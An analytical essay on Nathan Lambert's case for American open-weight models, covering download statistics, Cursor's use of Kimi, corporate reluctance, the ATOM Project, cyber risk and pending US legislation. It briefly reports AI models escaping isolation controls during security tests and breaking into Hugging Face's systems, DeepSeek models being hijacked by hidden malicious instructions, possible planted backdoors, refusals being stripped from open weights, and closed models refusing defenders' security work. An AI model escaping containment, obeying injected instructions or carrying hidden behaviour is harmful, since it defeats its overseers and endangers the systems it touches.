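The filter may also explain why *The ATOM Report* has two totals. Lambert and Brand say that the models they track had over 3 billion downloads, but their regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, and they don't reconcile the two. If the larger total includes the spikes, the filter removed about a billion downloads, more than twice China's lead of 428 million. It would help to know how those downloads were divided between the countries. Still, derivatives and tokens moved in the same direction as downloads, and those measures have different faults.

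The OpenRouter data include only each month's top ten models, so when Lambert and Brand put Meta's share at zero by August 2025, they mean that no Llama model made the list. The shares also cover only open models, so 72.7% is not China's share of all AI use.

China's lead is much smaller in an independent study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The study used Hugging Face's internal records up to August 2025 and counted each user at most once a day per model. Its main figures exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading those. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, automatically fetches an old Meta model whenever its developers test their code. Among models created in the last year of the study, Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Most of the rest went to individuals and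 online communities, many of whom repackage the labs' models. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%, the reverse of their order in Lambert's totals.

Some of that difference comes from the period, which includes the excitement over R1 and ends before Qwen's steepest growth. The study also covers image and speech models, which Lambert leaves out. The stricter counting probably matters too, since repeated automatic downloads are most common for small models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributed a far larger Chinese lead, 44.2% to 27.9%, to the same study. It listed 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, more than the 2.2 billion in the study's entire dataset, so its numbers must come from a different count, perhaps the study's public dashboard. Longpre and colleagues warn that the dashboard relies on less precise data. They also consider OpenRouter's users and models too limited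 to represent the whole market.

None of these sources shows where users live. When a reader asked how many American programmers were downloading Chinese models, Lambert replied that Hugging Face doesn't offer that breakdown. The regional figures group models by where they were made, and an unknown part of the total for Chinese models comes from users in China.

### Researchers and start-ups

Researchers choose Qwen largely because its small models are affordable. Interconnects' review of 2025, which Dataconomy quotes, also called it the choice for many problems, "especially in terms of multilinguality." Once a model becomes the default, researchers have another reason to pick it, because they can more easily compare new results with earlier ones from the same model.

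Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, used both a small Qwen model and a large Kimi one. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a test of whether training a model on more code before reinforcement learning improves the results afterward. Cursor tried three amounts of extra training on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra training also earned higher rewards. Cursor could then spend heavily on a bigger model with some confidence that the method would work.

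For the product itself, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Kimi scored 83.2% on a test of coding knowledge, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model keeps track of a file through many edits and how well it predicts Cursor's own code. The team chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. They ignored benchmarks for coding agents because reinforcement learning changes the abilities they measure so much. A company that plans to retrain a model may therefore rank the Chinese labs differently from a public leaderboard.

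Cursor trained K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its software. A Cursor vice president said only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. The launch announcement hadn't mentioned Kimi. A developer found the name in an internal label, and a Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said the use was authorized through a commercial partnership. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi model, but it is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so its dependence on Moonshot may not last.

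All of this might add only a handful of downloads on Hugging Face, although it put Moonshot's work inside a leading coding product. Lambert had already noted in his early-2026 essay that large Chinese models were crucial to many American start-ups that wanted to build their own models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The heads of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the start-up Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

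### The companies that refuse

These examples seem to contradict what Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* in May 2025, that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own servers, because the models come from China. Cloud providers had rushed to offer the models, but fewer customers than expected were building with them. He had seen employers avoid Chinese online services because they couldn't complete the legal checks, but he was shocked to hear that the reluctance extended to downloaded weights. He relied on personal experience and on many people agreeing with him on social media. He gave no count and acknowledged that he might be wrong about the scale.

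The compliance objection is strongest for online services, where a customer's data goes to a company subject to Chinese law. It is weaker for downloaded weights, which can't send data to their makers by themselves, as Lambert acknowledged in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. Lawyers also objected to some American models. Lambert noted that Llama and Gemma, then the main American alternatives, had much more restrictive licenses than the Chinese models, which might lead an IT department to reject them.

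To assess censorship, Lambert used results from SpeechMap, a project that sends models controversial requests and records which ones they refuse. The Chinese models evaded many questions about China, but DeepSeek's chat model was among the most permissive tested on American political speech. Microsoft and Perplexity had each released a version of R1 meant to be less censored, but on American topics neither differed much from the original, and Microsoft's refused outright more often than any other model based on DeepSeek V3. Lambert doubted that many Western companies would care how a model answered questions about China, which is reasonable for a coding tool but less so for a news service or a school.

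The worry about hidden behavior is harder to answer, because a model might insert a security flaw into the code it writes, or subtly favor certain views, only in circumstances that nobody thinks to test. Lambert knew of no evidence of tampering and thought the models of the time were very likely safe. But he argued that Chinese labs could never fully convince Western companies of this without releasing their training data, and that many buyers expected the risk to grow as AI became more important to geopolitics. Nearly every American open-weight model is also released without its training data, so the difference lies in how far a buyer trusts the developer and the government it answers to. Even with the data, checking trillions of tokens for something planted would be very difficult.

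Later tests have found weaknesses but no proof of sabotage. CAISI, the US government center, evaluated DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025 and reported that malicious instructions hidden in a task could hijack them much more easily than American models. It also found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, checked the report's performance scores against DeepSeek's own. Three roughly matched, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was very different. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton has since documented vulnerability risks in code from Chinese models, according to Enterprise DNA's *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business*. Such flaws matter to a buyer whatever their cause, but ordinary shortcomings in training could explain them.

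Companies now also have a political reason for caution. In April 2026 two House committees asked Airbnb and Cursor's parent company to explain their use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*), and in July they wrote to DoorDash. The chairmen acknowledged that companies choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customization, according to the House Select Committee on China's statement on the DoorDash letter, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

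Both accounts can be true, because the known users are mostly technology companies, while Lambert was writing chiefly about large organizations with cautious IT departments. No public survey shows how many companies refuse to use Chinese models. The best indirect support for his claim may be the success of GPT-OSS. In the same essay, Lambert suggested that this reluctance might be one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing an open model. OpenAI released GPT-OSS a few months later, and its rapid uptake is what one would expect if many companies had been waiting for a capable American model they were allowed to use.

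## Lambert's case on US strategy and security

Lambert wants the United States to make open models good enough that its researchers and companies no longer depend on Chinese ones. He made the case in a July 2025 essay, "The American DeepSeek Project". He argues that researchers and new companies build on the best open models, that those models now come from China, and that depending on them weakens US influence and security. He also argues that no government can effectively ban files that anyone can copy, so the country should build better models of its own.

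### The argument step by step

Lambert states the first premise most fully in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the founding text of the ATOM Project, from August 2025. He says that closed labs spend most of their resources on the next model, while outside researchers work on ideas that may take two to ten years or more to produce results. Those researchers need weights they can change. His best example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which outsiders have studied mostly on Qwen models. His other example, the Transformer (the design behind today's leading language models), is weaker because Google shared it by publishing a paper, which supports the case for open research more than the case for open weights. And the first reasoning model came from a closed lab, although the release of R1 then let everyone else study how such models work.

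The second premise was easy to defend in August 2025. The ATOM text listed at least five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one, and only one leading American lab, Meta. OpenAI released GPT-OSS that month, and Amazon's Ergo has since come close to the Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scores higher than Ergo, so the premise holds, but by a smaller margin.

The risk of depending on Chinese models is harder to assess. The ATOM text says that the maker of a widely used open model gains attention and soft power, and it mentions worries about backdoors and censored answers. But a company that has downloaded Kimi K2.5 can keep and retrain it, and nobody in Beijing can switch it off. A Chinese lab could only withhold its next model, which would hurt users within months because models become outdated so quickly. The text also likens cheap Chinese models to the dumping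 of subsidized exports, which fits poorly with Lambert's view that the labs chose openness for their own commercial reasons.

By December 2026, the most immediate danger Lambert described was that the US government would abruptly cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. In the podcast *Amazon's Ergo Open Model, US-China Gap Check-In, Escalating Geopolitics* (2026), he told Brand that the country was "one cyberattack done by a Chinese open-weight model away" from this. He thought a cutoff would be bad policy, but he wanted American companies to have a trusted alternative before it happened.

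Lambert argues that a ban on open models would take the United States out of the field while the models remained available. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, he wrote that if Americans stop building the best open models, another country will build them and become the center of the technology. In June he made the case for general readers with Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected. Lambert and Xu (2026) published their article, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be a Mistake*, themselves after the media outlets they approached turned it down.

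A ban could still have a large effect without stopping every copy. The largest models need data-center hardware, and American cloud companies would obey an order to stop serving Kimi. If the aim were to deny Chinese labs customers and revenue, an incomplete ban might be enough. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would ignore the ban, so it would do much less against them. Lambert's claim is therefore stronger for security than for trade.

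### The plan and what it would cost

The ATOM text calls for at least one American lab, and preferably several, that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading AI chips. Its goals include models at the frontier within 6 to 12 months and a range of smaller ones, ideally with their data and code. According to the text, teams of fifty to a few hundred people usually train the top models. *Can America Catch Up?*, from It's FOSS, lists early supporters of the project, including OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue. Lambert described the project as a community movement and said he wasn't raising money or starting an organization.

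In an interview with the talk show TBPN that July, he had presented public spending on computing power as cheap insurance against Chinese dominance. He estimated that access to 10,000 chips would cost at least $100 million, as Slashdot reported. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that sum would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months and leave nothing for salaries or data. His own estimate for running DeepSeek for a year was around $500 million, so the $100 million is better read as the cost of getting started.

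In *What comes next with open models* (March 2026), Lambert wrote that very few businesses have "a real monetary reason" to build open models and that most do it out of hope, principle or generosity. In April he proposed a model consortium. Sharing the cost makes sense when no single company would gain enough to pay it alone, but the members would have to agree on what to build, and some would be competitors. He also prepared testimony for Congress and published an expanded version in September.

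Money may not be the main obstacle. The ATOM text said that America already had the talent, computing power and capital, and only needed to get them to the right place. In November 2026 Lambert quoted Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that the most talented people mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, and that the rest are split across a hundred start-ups. Lambert agreed completely, and added that billions of dollars and solid people might still not be enough. This is much less optimistic than the view in 2025, and it counts against any plan that consists mainly of buying chips.

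### What American companies have built

The ATOM Project's 12 months ended in August 2026 without an American open model that matched Kimi K3. The best candidates came later, from Thinking Machines and Amazon, and Nvidia supplied much of the money.

Nvidia has an unusually clear motive to support open models. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), Lambert explains that if a few closed labs dominate, they may design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits. Nvidia trains its own Nemotron models and has announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up. In October, Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, a mixture of experts that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time.

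Much of this depended on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also defended open models in Washington. On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced his resignation. Two days later, Lambert called it a major setback and predicted that Huang's funding for open models would "very likely dry up." Nvidia's chair then said that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but the board reinstated him within days, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Huang returned to all his former positions on November 23. In December, Lambert and Brand called the episode "Jensen's blip."

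The forecast about funding therefore lost its main premise in nine days, but the risk behind it remains. Nvidia says independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, and the company is cooperating with government inquiries. If American open models depend this heavily on one person's enthusiasm, they are in a weaker position than Chinese ones, which come from several competing labs.

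Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on November 5. Lambert called it the best Western open-weight model in a while, but said it was far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company was reportedly close to raising money at a $40 billion valuation, but he doubted the money would keep it near the best closed models for long.

Ergo surprised him more, because Amazon had shut its main AI lab in July. Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China, the commercial demand Lambert had found lacking in March. The license is less encouraging, because Amazon wants a share of revenue from some users. Brand called the spread of such terms "two steps backwards." In a passage from spring 2026 that PodRocket reproduces, Lambert said that American models with competitive scores and truly permissive licenses win many users, and gave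 GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3 and Google's Gemma 4 as examples. Ergo's adoption will show whether a strong American model can win as many users on stricter terms.

### Open weights and cyberattacks

Lambert begins his security argument by saying that open models trail closed ones by some months, which gives society a warning of what is coming and a chance to prepare. The first difficult test of this argument came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners. Many people feared that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before anyone had fixed the flaws.

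Lambert thought this alarm misguided. People had raised similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both times the fears had passed. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have eight trillion parameters and need roughly 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. He thought it would therefore help the best attackers without arming "every teenager connected to the internet." He called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing." But he didn't know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos, or how much defenders could repair in the time they had. He also accepted that cyber abuse might make it "morally grey" to release open models above some level of ability.

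An attack in July supported Lambert's case in one respect. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because their makers restrict cybersecurity work, so the company used Zhipu's open model, GLM. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) used the case to argue that defenders need open models they can run without anyone's permission. He wrote that banning Chinese open models would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities and weaken the motive to prepare for it. Law-abiding defenders would stop using the models, but attackers would keep their copies.

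The example is good but narrow. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would carry out its requests, and a closed lab could provide one by approving defenders in advance. Lambert answers that a single private company shouldn't decide who gets to secure essential infrastructure. Defenders would also need to have that approval before the attack. But an American open model would have served just as well, so the example supports open-weight models in general more than Chinese ones.

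By early October, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine," meaning more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

Then researchers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and an old flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting service, and people began to talk of "Black October." On October 30 Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote that he was no cybersecurity expert, that he was nervous, and that he wasn't sure "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. But he largely stood by his view. He expected companies to adopt open models faster than most attackers,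 who have fewer resources, and he suspected, though he was very unsure, that closed models had found most of the new flaws.

His revision doesn't account for timing. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos, less than the shortest delay he had called a blessing, but those months still gave Anthropic's partners time to find and repair flaws. A quiet September with GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence of what an open Mythos would have done in April, when much of that work hadn't started. If the delay is as valuable as Lambert says, removing it would probably have done harm. In August he had also written that we are lucky open models are only three to nine months behind, because researchers can study something close to the frontier. Both benefits are real, but a longer delay that helps defenders also leaves researchers further from the frontier, and he hasn't said how short the gap could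 get before the danger outweighs the value to research.

A month without a disaster is weak evidence, because attackers need time to build tools and successful espionage stays hidden. Lambert himself thinks foreign adversaries have likely used these models to gather information secretly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects more generally that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as summarized in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If the developer later discovers a danger, it can only publish a warning, whereas a closed lab could shut off its model the same day. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. Lambert and Brand's October podcast linked to two companies that sell access to models altered in this way, including a DeepSeek model.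 Their customers don't need their own chips, which weakens Lambert's April argument that the cost of hardware would keep most attackers out.

Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model, to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to the page and that finding a flaw is only one of several steps, but he agrees that the rest are doable.

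Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Lambert is right that the worst predictions haven't come true, including the "actual disaster" that the podcaster Rob Wiblin expected if criminals got hold of Mythos. But he no longer expects the calm to last, and wrote in November that a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if." The main disagreement is whether a ban would prevent such an attack. Lambert's point that attackers would keep their copies is hard to answer for models already released, but less persuasive for future ones. He expects Beijing to stop encouraging open weights if they spread serious risks, but GLM-5.3 came out only weeks after Xi's public commitment to openness.

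Some proposals fall between a ban and no rules. Asad Ramzanali told a Senate committee in July that the government should require testing before release and make developers reduce the risks found, in ways suited to open and closed models. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) adds that no such requirement should amount to a ban on open weights. This would partly address Amodei's concern before release, the only stage when that can help. The requirement would be hard to enforce on a lab in Beijing, though American companies that host its models might have to comply.

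### What Washington has done

Kimi K3 made the question urgent in July 2026, when the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior White House official also accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable to build K3. The release dates make this accusation doubtful.

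The industry pushed back with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 200, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was the only major AI company that hadn't signed, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Both sides had money at stake, because open models help Nvidia sell chips and limits on them would help closed labs. That benefit to closed labs is why Trump's adviser David Sacks warned of regulatory capture.

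No general ban followed, and most of the activity was in Congress. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had neither banned commercial use of the models nor put their makers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Sacks had suggested that the closed labs' own defenses against distillation reduced the need for government action. Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions on November 15.

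| Proposal | Main effect | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill | Bars the Pentagon from using listed Chinese models and their derivatives | In the Senate proposal, October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced October 1 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Targets foreign distillation of American models | Not passed by mid-November |
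| AI Cyber Defense Act | Asks the US standards agency, NIST, for voluntary guidance against distillation | Announced October 22 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models and assesses foreign ones | Passed a House subcommittee September 1 |

The two procurement proposals could reach well beyond the Pentagon and federal offices. Under the FIREWALL Act, a company like Cursor might be unable to sell the government a product built on Kimi. Section 1651 also covers models substantially derived from restricted ones by distillation. If read broadly, it could cover Nvidia's Nemotron models, which draw a good deal on Chinese open models. A rule against Chinese AI might then exclude one of the main American alternatives. Congressional leaders hadn't yet released the final defense bill as of December 4 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

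Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. That distinction matters to Lambert's side because a loose definition could apply to researchers who train, with permission, on the outputs of open models.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act comes closest to his program. It would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and publicly compare American models with Chinese ones on cost, performance and use. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) mentions no money for chips or training, the core of the ATOM Project's request. The subcommittee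 sent the bill to the full committee, but committee approval doesn't guarantee a floor vote. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). These proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its new session begins in January 2027.
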